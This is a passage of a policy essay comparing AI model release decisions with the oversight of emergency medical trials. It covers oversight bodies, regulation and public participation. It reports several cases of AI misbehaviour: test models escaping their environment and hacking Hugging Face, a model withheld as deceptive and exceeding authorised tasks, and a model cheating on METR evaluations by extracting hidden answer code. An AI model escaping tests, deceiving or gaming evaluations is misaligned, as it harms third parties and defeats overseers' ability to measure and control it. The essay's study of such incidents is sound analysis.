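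Group trials do suggest a better way to monitor a release. A company could offer a model in some randomly chosen regions first and compare them with the rest. This would fit van de Poel's condition that organisers scale up deliberately, to limit harm and learn more. The comparison would work best for local effects, such as those on schools or hiring. Fraudulent messages written with the model can also reach people in the other regions, and harm there would make the model look safer than it is.

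### Self-driving cars and the problem of opting out

Tests of self-driving cars expose competent bystanders to danger on public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road near Tempe, Arizona. According to Mollen, the software did not recognise her as something the car might hit, the person monitoring the car was looking at a phone, and Uber had lower standards for its test drivers than other companies. Neither Uber nor the state had told the public about the test, and Uber suspended its Arizona tests only after her death.

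An emergency drug trial would have needed an outside board, public disclosure and a monitoring plan before it began. All three requirements could have applied to Uber on the same principles. A regulator could also have limited how many cars Uber ran, on which streets and at what hours. A general model is much harder to limit in this way, although a company can restrict who has access to it.

Telling the public about the test would not have given Herzberg much of a choice. Mollen calls it "coupling" when a test joins two options that used to be separate. Once the test began, people in Tempe could no longer use the road without being part of an experiment. A clearer case is a house in Delft that researchers built to try out new technology on its residents, who can leave the experiment only by moving out.

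AI couples options in the same way when it becomes part of services people need. Mollen asks how anyone could opt out of a system being tested at their workplace or in a government office. Taylor expects AI to end up in the basic layers of software that people can hardly avoid. Kane notes that people can switch off location tracking in a social media app, but a ride-hailing app still needs it. Giving up the smartphone would cut them off from much of their community.

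Van de Poel's conditions include a right to withdraw, but this right faces the same difficulty that led him to give up individual consent. People can withdraw from a system that needs their records or their cooperation. A hospital could mark the file of a patient who does not want AI to read it, and the mark would work like the opt-out bracelet that paramedics look for. But an opt-out cannot protect someone from a fraudulent phone call made with AI. A company that offers an opt-out should therefore say which effects it covers and should not count it as protection against the others.

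The EU's AI Act requires informed consent for some tests of high-risk AI in real-world conditions. Mollen warns that testers cannot meet such a requirement if they cannot identify the people affected. Testers may then have to choose a more controlled setting, which makes the test safer but less realistic.

### Undisclosed AI on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to change it. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) report in *How Far Did They Go?* that the AI accounts posted 1,532 comments. For some of these comments, other models first guessed the recipient's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The researchers told the forum's moderators only after the experiment ended.

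The researchers defended themselves in terms close to the emergency rule. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes them as saying that the topic was very important to society and that disclosing the AI would have made the study "unfeasible". They said they had read every comment to make sure it was harmless. The university, which had approved the study, later gave the lead researcher a formal warning but maintained that the risks were minimal.

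The claim about feasibility is weak. A label on each comment would have spoiled a test of undisclosed AI, but researchers could study much the same question with recruited participants, as in an earlier randomized trial, cited by Jaidka and Ahmed, in which people debated a personalised model. OpenAI had also tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without posting anything. Neither method shows how undisclosed AI performs among people who don't know they are in a study, but they answer enough of the question to make deception much harder to justify.

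Unlike most AI companies, the researchers also had representatives to consult. The forum's moderators said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first, though they would probably have refused this study because it broke the forum's rules. But an expected refusal does not make asking impracticable, and the FDA has accepted that waiving consent is unethical where people would say no. A reader of Retraction Watch's article suggested asking members in general terms whether they would accept some deceptive posts for research. That would not have revealed which comments came from AI.

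The university's claim about risk is doubtful too. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 657 comments (43%) claimed a personal identity or experience. Accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried that members would stop trusting that they were talking to people. That loss of trust would harm the whole forum, and a board that looks only at the risk to each reader could miss it.

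### Does failing the conditions count against a release?

A critic could argue that the company is not entitled to go ahead with a general release, because the release has neither people's consent nor the features that justify doing without consent in an emergency trial.

A defender of AI deployment can reply that ordinary technologies never met these conditions either. Nobody asked pedestrians to consent to the first cars, which killed people who gained nothing from them. If the argument would also have ruled out cars and electricity, it is too strong. Van de Poel's definition partly answers this objection, because it counts a new AI model as experimental but no longer counts cars. But every familiar technology was once new, and society's later acceptance of it does not show that anyone had the right to introduce it.

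The defender is right that failing the conditions does not settle the matter, because the emergency rule is one way to justify risk without consent and public authorisation may be another. But the comparison with ordinary technology also counts against an unregulated release. Governments now license drivers, set safety standards for cars and require owners to carry insurance, and courts can order compensation. Much of this came after many deaths, but cars spread over decades, while a company can make a model available to millions of people in a day. The absence of anyone who can refuse or stop a release is therefore a stronger objection than the lack of urgent need or direct benefit, because society now expects someone to have that power over other dangerous products.

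### What carries over

Some parts of the emergency rule need little change to apply to AI deployment. An outside body could have the power to refuse a release, and a company could publish the risks beforehand and the results afterwards. If one regulator or reviewer refused, the company could be required to send the reasons to the others, as a trial sponsor must.

| Part of the emergency rule | For a general AI release |
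|---|---|
| Outside body that can refuse | Carries over |
| Disclosure before and after | Carries over |
| Passing on refusals | Carries over |
| Testing on consenting people first | Carries over |
| Community consultation | Needs a new way to define the community |
| Monitoring and stopping | Needs comparison groups or open records, and a model the company can withdraw |
| Named people responsible | Needs dividing among several companies |
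| Direct benefit to each person exposed | Fails |
| A relative who can refuse | Fails |
| Individual opt-out | Fails for effects that spread through society |

The relative's role does not carry over to AI deployment because bystanders can speak for themselves. Responsibility also has to be divided among the companies involved. A trial has a sponsor and an investigator at each site, but with AI one company may train a model, another may build a product on it and a third may use it on the public. Mollen notes that an organisation that only pays for access cannot repair the model when something goes wrong, though it can change how it uses the model or stop using it.

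Consultation needs the most rethinking. According to Mollen, scientists agree that they should involve the community before a field trial of a gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population, but they disagree about who belongs to that community. An AI company has the same problem and doesn't have a trial site to start from. It could consult people likely to suffer each harm it expects, such as frequent targets of fraud or workers in jobs exposed to AI, but this would still miss people harmed in ways that nobody foresaw.

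Nobody knows how well such an adapted system would work. According to a summary of Peterson's textbook from Oxford University Press, no institution has formally tested the idea of treating new technologies as monitored social experiments. By contrast, researchers have run trials under the emergency rule for three decades, and some of those trials failed.

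## Who decides today whether a frontier model is released?

In the United States, Britain and the European Union, the company that built a frontier model (one among the most capable of its time) decides whether to release it. Governments test some models beforehand and sometimes ask for changes, and EU officials can restrict a model or fine its developer. But no company has to wait for outside approval, unlike the sponsor of an emergency trial. OpenAI has published much of its procedure, so outsiders can follow its decisions from the first tests to the launch.

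### Release comes in degrees

Companies usually open access to a model in stages, starting with their own staff, then sometimes a few outside partners, and later customers and the general public. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download and run it. A company can withdraw access after any of the earlier stages, but not after it has published the weights.

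Different users can also get different versions of a model. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic says that the two products it launched on 9 November use the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

Anthropic therefore had to decide whether to release the model, which safeguards to attach and which applicants to trust. A patient whose hospital runs old software may have more at stake in the choice of applicants than in the public launch, because one applicant might fix flaws in that software and another might exploit them. Because a model can be released in degrees, an overseer could also allow staff use but hold back the public launch, much as a review board can demand changes to a trial instead of approving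 or rejecting it outright.

### Who decides inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers every frontier model the company plans to release. Staff run automated tests and report the model's capabilities to the Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. After reading a report on the safeguards, the group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or recommend stronger protection.

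The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The group cannot block a release by withholding its advice, because the company's leaders can decide without it. The leaders also appoint the group's members to one-year terms. A data monitoring committee also can only advise, but it is independent.

OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. The reasoning is understandable, since bystanders already face the danger from the other model, but the provision lets the least careful company influence what the others do. It has no obvious parallel in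 medicine, where a review board would not normally relax a trial's safeguards because another hospital had dropped them.

The procedure also covers only certain harms. OpenAI tracks risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, adds harmful manipulation and loss of control. The framework covers risks of severe harm, including a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

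In the hypothetical release described earlier, about ten of 10,000 bystanders suffer serious harm, at a total cost of $5 million. That is one two-hundredth of the $1 billion figure, and the harm comes from scattered events, not one incident. OpenAI may deal with such harms under other policies, but it could complete this review correctly without asking what justifies the risk to those 10,000 people.

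### A committee that can say no

OpenAI's nonprofit parent has more formal power than the advisory group. In October 2025 OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public. Directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they make safety and security decisions. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require changes, including halting a release.

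The committee has used this power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed a model on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back. But outsiders do not know the details of when or why the committee acted, so it is hard to judge whether two formal requests were too few.

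Its independence is also weak. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only nonprofit board member who was not also on the company's board. The agreements require a second such director within a year of the restructuring. The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

The two attorneys general are elected, so American voters have an indirect link to OpenAI's decisions. The link is weak because the officials set conditions for the company's structure but do not approve individual models.

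### A shelved model and earlier reviews

OpenAI sometimes decides not to release a model. The Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

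This is good evidence that an internal review can stop a commercially valuable product, but weaker evidence that it would stop the next one, because the company wrote the standard, ran the tests and could have accepted the risk. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

By then OpenAI had introduced reviews at earlier stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes separate precautions for research, staff use and external release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI also wants safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still called these an aspiration, because AI models are harder to analyse this way than aircraft or nuclear plants.

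The earlier reviews address a gap, because a model can harm outsiders before anyone decides to release it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 AI agents took part, stealing credentials and copying private code. Not For Private Gain describes several moments when staff could have stopped the testing. On 27 June, responders connected suspicious activity to the test but advised that it was not necessary to stop the test. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI realised that its models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face had made it public.

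Nobody outside OpenAI has established whether the Safety and Security Committee knew about the earlier warning signs. A power to refuse a release is of little use here, because the decisions that exposed Hugging Face were about testing, and ordinary staff made them in the course of their work.

OpenAI has since adopted a stopping rule. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), monitoring software must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or test. The rule works much faster than a data monitoring committee and puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. But the company's own teams judge the alarm, and the software relies partly on the model's written reasoning, which does not always reflect what the model is doing.

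Another weakness is that OpenAI has had to write some rules after it needed them. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The April 2025 framework had left the safeguards for such models to a future update. OpenAI had promised that update in August but had not yet published it when it announced the rating. To its credit, it did apply a label that brings stricter requirements. But researchers in an emergency trial must get approval for a monitoring and stopping plan before the first patient, whereas OpenAI was still working out its safeguards after it had built the model.

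### What outside evaluators may do and publish

Developers also let outside organisations test their models. One of the best known is METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, partly by estimating its "time horizon". A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how many hours the task would take a skilled human.

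The estimate depended on how cheating was treated. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. For example, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer to a task.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | About 11 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

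METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the general trend in AI progress and partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. An independent evaluator can therefore depend on the company's evidence even when it reaches its own conclusion.

METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its account of the evaluation before publication. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on private information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

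Newer arrangements give evaluators more freedom. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees', and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

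A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* said that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. The arrangements include an agreed scope for each organisation and rules on disputes and conflicts of interest. Each organisation publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay could push a warning past the launch, too late to influence the decision to launch.

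An evaluator's independence also depends on how it is funded. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have provided access and computing credits. Companies may have more influence through access than through money, since an evaluator that loses access has little to evaluate. METR has also assessed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without any company's involvement. It could do so because anyone can download those models, but this also meant that they could no longer be recalled, whatever METR found.

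Embedded evaluators are better placed than a data monitoring committee in that they can publish their concerns. But they too can only advise, so if they believed a model was too dangerous to release and the company disagreed, the company would decide.

### An American review that companies may decline

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gives the federal government a part in some release decisions. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

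All of this is voluntary. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or advance approval for new models. Congress could still require a licence by law.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the NSA, not a civilian regulator, makes the decision, so it will probably happen as secret intelligence work rather than under publicly debated rules. The order does not define advanced hacking ability, and developers learn the results only "as appropriate", so they would have little basis for challenging a designation. Bystanders would have even less, because they might not know about the designation. The review covers only hacking, so a model that helped people commit fraud by other means could pass.

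Companies may find it hard to stay out of the scheme. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order contains no penalty for staying out, but warn that companies that do so may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts or early access to models. Hess (2026) observed in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that two months after the order, people were still asking whether the scheme was truly voluntary.

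The government had already gone further with GPT-5.6. On 24 June, Altman told staff that the government wanted OpenAI to release the model first to a short list of trusted partners. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. The request grew out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology. Stan calls it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

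For those weeks, officials seem to have had something close to a veto over individual customers, although no licensing law gave them one. This arrangement had some of what Schmidt calls input legitimacy, because an elected government was restraining a private company, and some people will find that reassuring. But it had little throughput legitimacy, because the public could not see the criteria and a rejected customer had no obvious way to appeal.

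The order's formal review process was no more open. The administration finished it by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported two days later that the White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. On 4 August, officials met leading technology companies. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the plan would leave out cheaper models with downloadable weights. This exemption would spare small developers a burden and may be reasonable if their models are less capable, but it would also cover models that nobody can recall once their weights have been downloaded.

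More than 25 organisations from the political left and right then asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy helped the largest companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had previewed it to selected companies but had mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The secrecy is partly defensible, because publishing the exact tests could help a developer train a model to pass them or show attackers what to look for. But that risk doesn't justify hiding who reviews a model, how long they take and what happens if they object.

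### California, Europe and Britain

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, publish reports on their models, and tell the authorities about critical safety incidents. Developers do not need the state's approval to release a model, but they can face penalties for breaking their own plans.

A company that risks a penalty for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less, and Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI did so when it wrote a separate plan to comply with the law. In the older framework, OpenAI commits to working with outside testers when it thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. In the newer plan, it "may solicit and obtain input" from them. The newer plan also deals mostly with models OpenAI has released externally, although the Hugging Face attack came from models under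 test. OpenAI answers that the two documents together describe its practices, and that the older one can go beyond what the law requires. But the campaigners argue that the state can enforce only the weaker promises in the newer plan.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

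Companies do not need the Commission's approval before launching each model, so its power is more like ordering a product recall than like a review board's refusal. The Commission may still influence release decisions, because a company that fears losing the European market has a reason to be careful before launch.

It is unclear whether this power covers testing. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over models that had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such tests outside the law. If they are right, European law would not protect people from a model until it is released.

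Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, with the developers' cooperation. Levi and colleagues consider this government role more established than the American one, though both are voluntary. The institute can warn developers, and its public reports can embarrass them, but it cannot forbid a release.

None of these authorities answers to bystanders in the rest of the world.

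### Compared with medical oversight

The table compares a review board and a data monitoring committee with the bodies that have some part in AI releases.

| Body | Power over a release or trial | Independence from the company | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review board | Can forbid | Partial; may belong to the trial's hospital | Little, though other boards should hear of refusals |
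| Data monitoring committee | Advises | Strong | Little during the trial |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advises | None; company leaders appoint it | Test results and reasons that OpenAI publishes |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can delay or forbid | Weak; boards overlap | Almost nothing |
| Embedded evaluators | Advise | Fairly strong, but they need access | Their reports, with redactions |
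| US federal review | Can ask for delay | Strong | No published rules as of 10 September 2026 |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Advises | Strong, but testing is voluntary | Some findings |
| California | Can penalise broken plans | Strong | Plans and reports that companies must publish |
| European Commission | Can restrict a model | Strong | Summaries of companies' safety plans |

The committee that can stop an OpenAI release in advance has close ties to the company, and the evaluators who are freest to speak cannot stop a release. The Commission is independent and powerful, but a company can launch a model before the Commission has reviewed it. Medical oversight has also failed, as in the PolyHeme trial and the Minneapolis sedation studies, but an emergency trial cannot lawfully begin until two outside bodies, the FDA and a review board, have approved it.

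Neither the June order nor OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires anyone to tell other reviewers about a refusal, as the sponsor of a clinical trial must. If American officials objected to a model in a classified review, the British testers or the Commission might never learn why.

The public's role is mainly to read the documents that companies publish at or after a launch. Some companies have run separate projects to ask people for their views, but the rules for a release do not require anyone to consult the people at risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closest to providing for this. It reserves the company's right to seek advice from outside experts "and other stakeholders", but does not say who these stakeholders are or commit the company to responding to them.

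## What has public participation at AI companies changed?

Since 2022, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have asked thousands of people how their products should behave. Malkin and Alnemr (2024) report in *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* that Google has also commissioned such a project. Some of the answers have influenced products, but none of the projects described here asked people whether a company should release a model.

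### Public rules for a chatbot

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles. During training, a model compares possible responses and picks the one that fits a principle better, and these choices shape its later behaviour. Anthropic normally decides on the principles itself. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 1,002 US adults supplied the principles instead. Anthropic ran it with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that works on public input into technology.

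Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start. People cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and anything a constitution could not achieve. For example, they removed the statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to do so.

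The software then sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions, one of 708 people and one of 386. It scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

score = *P*(agree | group A) × *P*(agree | group B)

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution, equivalent to roughly 85% support in both groups. If 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one supported a statement, it would have the support of about 86% of all voters but would score only 0.665 and fail. With 86% support in each group, it would score 0.74 and pass.

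This scoring stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also excludes any rule that people seriously disagree about. On those questions, the developer's other choices determine how the model behaves. The researchers chose the threshold so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own, and they acknowledge that there was no single correct threshold.

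The researchers reworded the successful statements as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Then they trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts, but the public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Human raters slightly preferred the standard model for harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. When a user asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained why scientists accept that it happened, while the standard model refused to answer.

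The model trained with public input reflected the views of every US political group slightly less well than the standard model did, probably because it more often declined to give political opinions. Its constitution called for impartiality, so participants may have wanted this. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well a model follows its constitution, and they let the model resolve conflicts between principles.

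The experiment had a small effect on a product. In March 2024, Anthropic said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

### OpenAI's grants and rankings

In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme funded ten teams to test ways of gathering public views on AI behaviour. Their methods ranged from deliberative polls to having communities probe models for faults. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, objects that the teams' role was purely advisory and that their experiments were not connected to OpenAI's release decisions.

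OpenAI's later work on public participation was more directly connected to its products. Its Model Spec is the public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and *Collective alignment* (2025) then reported a full attempt to revise the document using public input.

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, about a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English. Each person reviewed between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking. A model also ranked the responses, following the Model Spec as it stood, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

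OpenAI used a researcher and an automated system to turn some of these disagreements into proposed changes. It adopted some proposals, postponed others, and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. In its internal review, OpenAI considered dangers that individual rankings could not reveal, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. This is a fair reason not to treat the rankings as binding. But OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so it could not confirm that it had understood their views. It also concedes that a process with many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy".

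OpenAI says it is less likely to change rules that rank higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy, especially platform-level rules, which users and outside developers cannot override. Public input therefore has the least influence over the rules that probably matter most to bystanders, who depend on limits that a malicious user cannot switch off.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

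### Meta's Community Forums

Meta's participants talk to one another, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's mostly worked alone. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab helps Meta recruit a representative sample in each country and prepare neutral briefing materials. Participants discuss proposals in online groups of eight to ten, moderated by an AI system, and question a panel of experts. They complete the same survey before and after the discussions.

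Of two early forums in 2022, one dealt with climate misinformation and the other with bullying in virtual worlds. Meta says the bullying forum directly influenced its decision to offer "mute assist", an automatic speech-detection tool, to people who build those worlds.

Meta's first forum on generative AI took place in October 2023, with 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Broxmeyer (2024) explains in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that Meta published the results so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them. In *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, Meta credits the forum with influencing user notifications, its approach to chatbot memory and a more neutral default style for AI agents.

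These effects are plausible, but Meta mostly says that the findings "informed" its decisions, so an outsider cannot tell what the company would have done without them. Participants overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots should draw on a user's past conversations, provided the user knows, but that also suits a company that wants to sell personalised products. A better test of influence would be a case in which the public wanted something the company did not.

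The next forum, in October 2024, involved 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. When the results came out, Stanford said in *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* that Meta would publish more about what it did with the results, and that Stanford would hold calls with past participants. As of March 2026, Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* listed findings but no product changes.

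In November 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash held a joint forum on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants were comfortable with agents doing repetitive or low-risk tasks, but wary of using them for complex medical or financial ones. They became more open to independent agents if users had to give final approval. CIP, which also took part, wrote in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that "deployment is happening right now", so companies were already making the decisions under discussion.

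### The bystander in front of the glasses

Meta held another forum that month, on wearable AI such as glasses that can see and record. The forum is especially relevant to bystanders, because the glasses record people who have not bought them. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* reports 550 participants from the United States and India, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) describes the American results in detail.

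The 319 American participants considered three proposals about recording.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Opposition after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses always process the surroundings and decide for themselves what to capture | 18.2% | 16.0% | 72.7% |
| The glasses choose what to capture but ask the wearer first | 41.3% | 46.0% | 32.9% |
| The wearer controls processing, and the glasses capture only on command | 72.5% | 85.5% | 3.4% |

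Opposition to the first proposal rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Participants worried about their own data and about people nearby who might not want the glasses to record them. But they also saw good uses for automatic processing, such as helping people with disabilities interpret their surroundings.

All three proposals give control to either the glasses or the wearer, and none gives the bystander a way to refuse. The 85.5% of people who support control by the wearer are choosing it over control by the glasses, which does not mean they would choose it over asking the bystander.

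Other proposals concerned who should decide how people use the glasses in public. After deliberation, 67.9% of the Americans supported letting people decide for themselves based on social norms, and 38.9% supported letting governments decide. Yet 64.5% opposed having no rules. Indian participants slightly preferred governments to decide. An American majority and an Indian majority could therefore give Meta different instructions for the same product.

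Meta says that its wearables teams "receive briefings" on the results. It does not name a feature that changed.

### Behaviour and release

The table sets out what each AI project asked and what followed.

| Project | People asked | Main question | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 | What principles should a chatbot follow? | One principle in Claude 3 |
| Democratic Inputs | Ten funded teams | How can companies gather public views? | Advice to OpenAI |
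| Collective alignment | About 1,000 | Which responses are best? | Some changes to the Model Spec |
| Meta, 2023 | 1,545 | What principles should guide chatbots? | Influence on memory, notifications and default style |
| Meta, 2024 | 887 | How should agents and users interact? | No product change listed |
| Industry-wide forum, 2025 | 503 | How should people use AI agents? | No product change listed |
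| Wearables forum, 2025 | 550 | Who should set the rules for AI glasses? | Briefings for product teams |

Participants were asked every question on the assumption that the product existed or soon would. OpenAI's participants could say that one response was better than another, but had no way to say that the model was not ready. The industry-wide forum came closest to addressing release, because deciding which tasks to give an agent is partly a deployment decision, but the companies did not promise to hold anything back.

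Public influence over a model's behaviour still matters. In the hypothetical release that would seriously harm about ten of 10,000 bystanders, if a rule proposed by the public made the model refuse more requests for help with fraud, and this halved the number of victims, the participants would have spared about five people. But nobody would have asked them whether the release justified harming the other five, or what evidence the company should need before going ahead.

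### What gets in the way inside companies

Some of the reasons for this narrow role are practical. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine people who worked at companies that develop AI and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. The interviewees thought public participation could help make AI good for society, but said that it takes a lot of money and staff time, that efforts are scattered within companies, and that companies have no incentive to be open about them. Some also worried about exploiting the people who take part.

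Another obstacle is that a general-purpose model has no clear context of use. People can say more about glasses in a classroom than about a model that might do almost anything. The Odyssean Institute complains that the public constitution project produced statements such as "AI should be more convenient", and blames the organisers for giving participants too little background. The vagueness may also come from the task, since participants had to write rules for every possible conversation at once.

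Groves and colleagues conclude that participation gives the public no decision-making power and has little lasting effect on the companies. Their evidence comes from a small sample and predates most of the projects described here. They also recruited some people who were known to be interested in participation, so companies without such staff may do even less. A lack of money or expertise now seems a weaker excuse than it was in 2022, because Meta has run several large forums and OpenAI has built a process for using public comments to change its rules. But the later projects have not given participants a binding say.

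### Who sets the questions

*Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* summarises a speech by Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext, which published the piece and promotes citizens' assemblies. She calls the companies' experiments important building blocks, but criticises them because the companies set the agenda, the results are only advisory, and the process falls short of established democratic standards. Some projects, for example, filter out people who know little about AI.

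For Collective Constitutional AI, Huang and colleagues screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because earlier pilots had produced poor data. They thought this would not distort the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. That figure could equally be a reason for concern, because it leaves out about four in ten people, all of whom a released model could affect. They also recommend educating participants more where people have had little contact with AI, which is a better answer than leaving them out.

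Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, add that a company may omit contentious subjects, intentionally or not, and so confine the discussion to changes that hardly disturb its business. They also object to the emphasis on consensus, because an agreement can hide that somebody was left out, and a majority may not notice a threat that only a small group feels.

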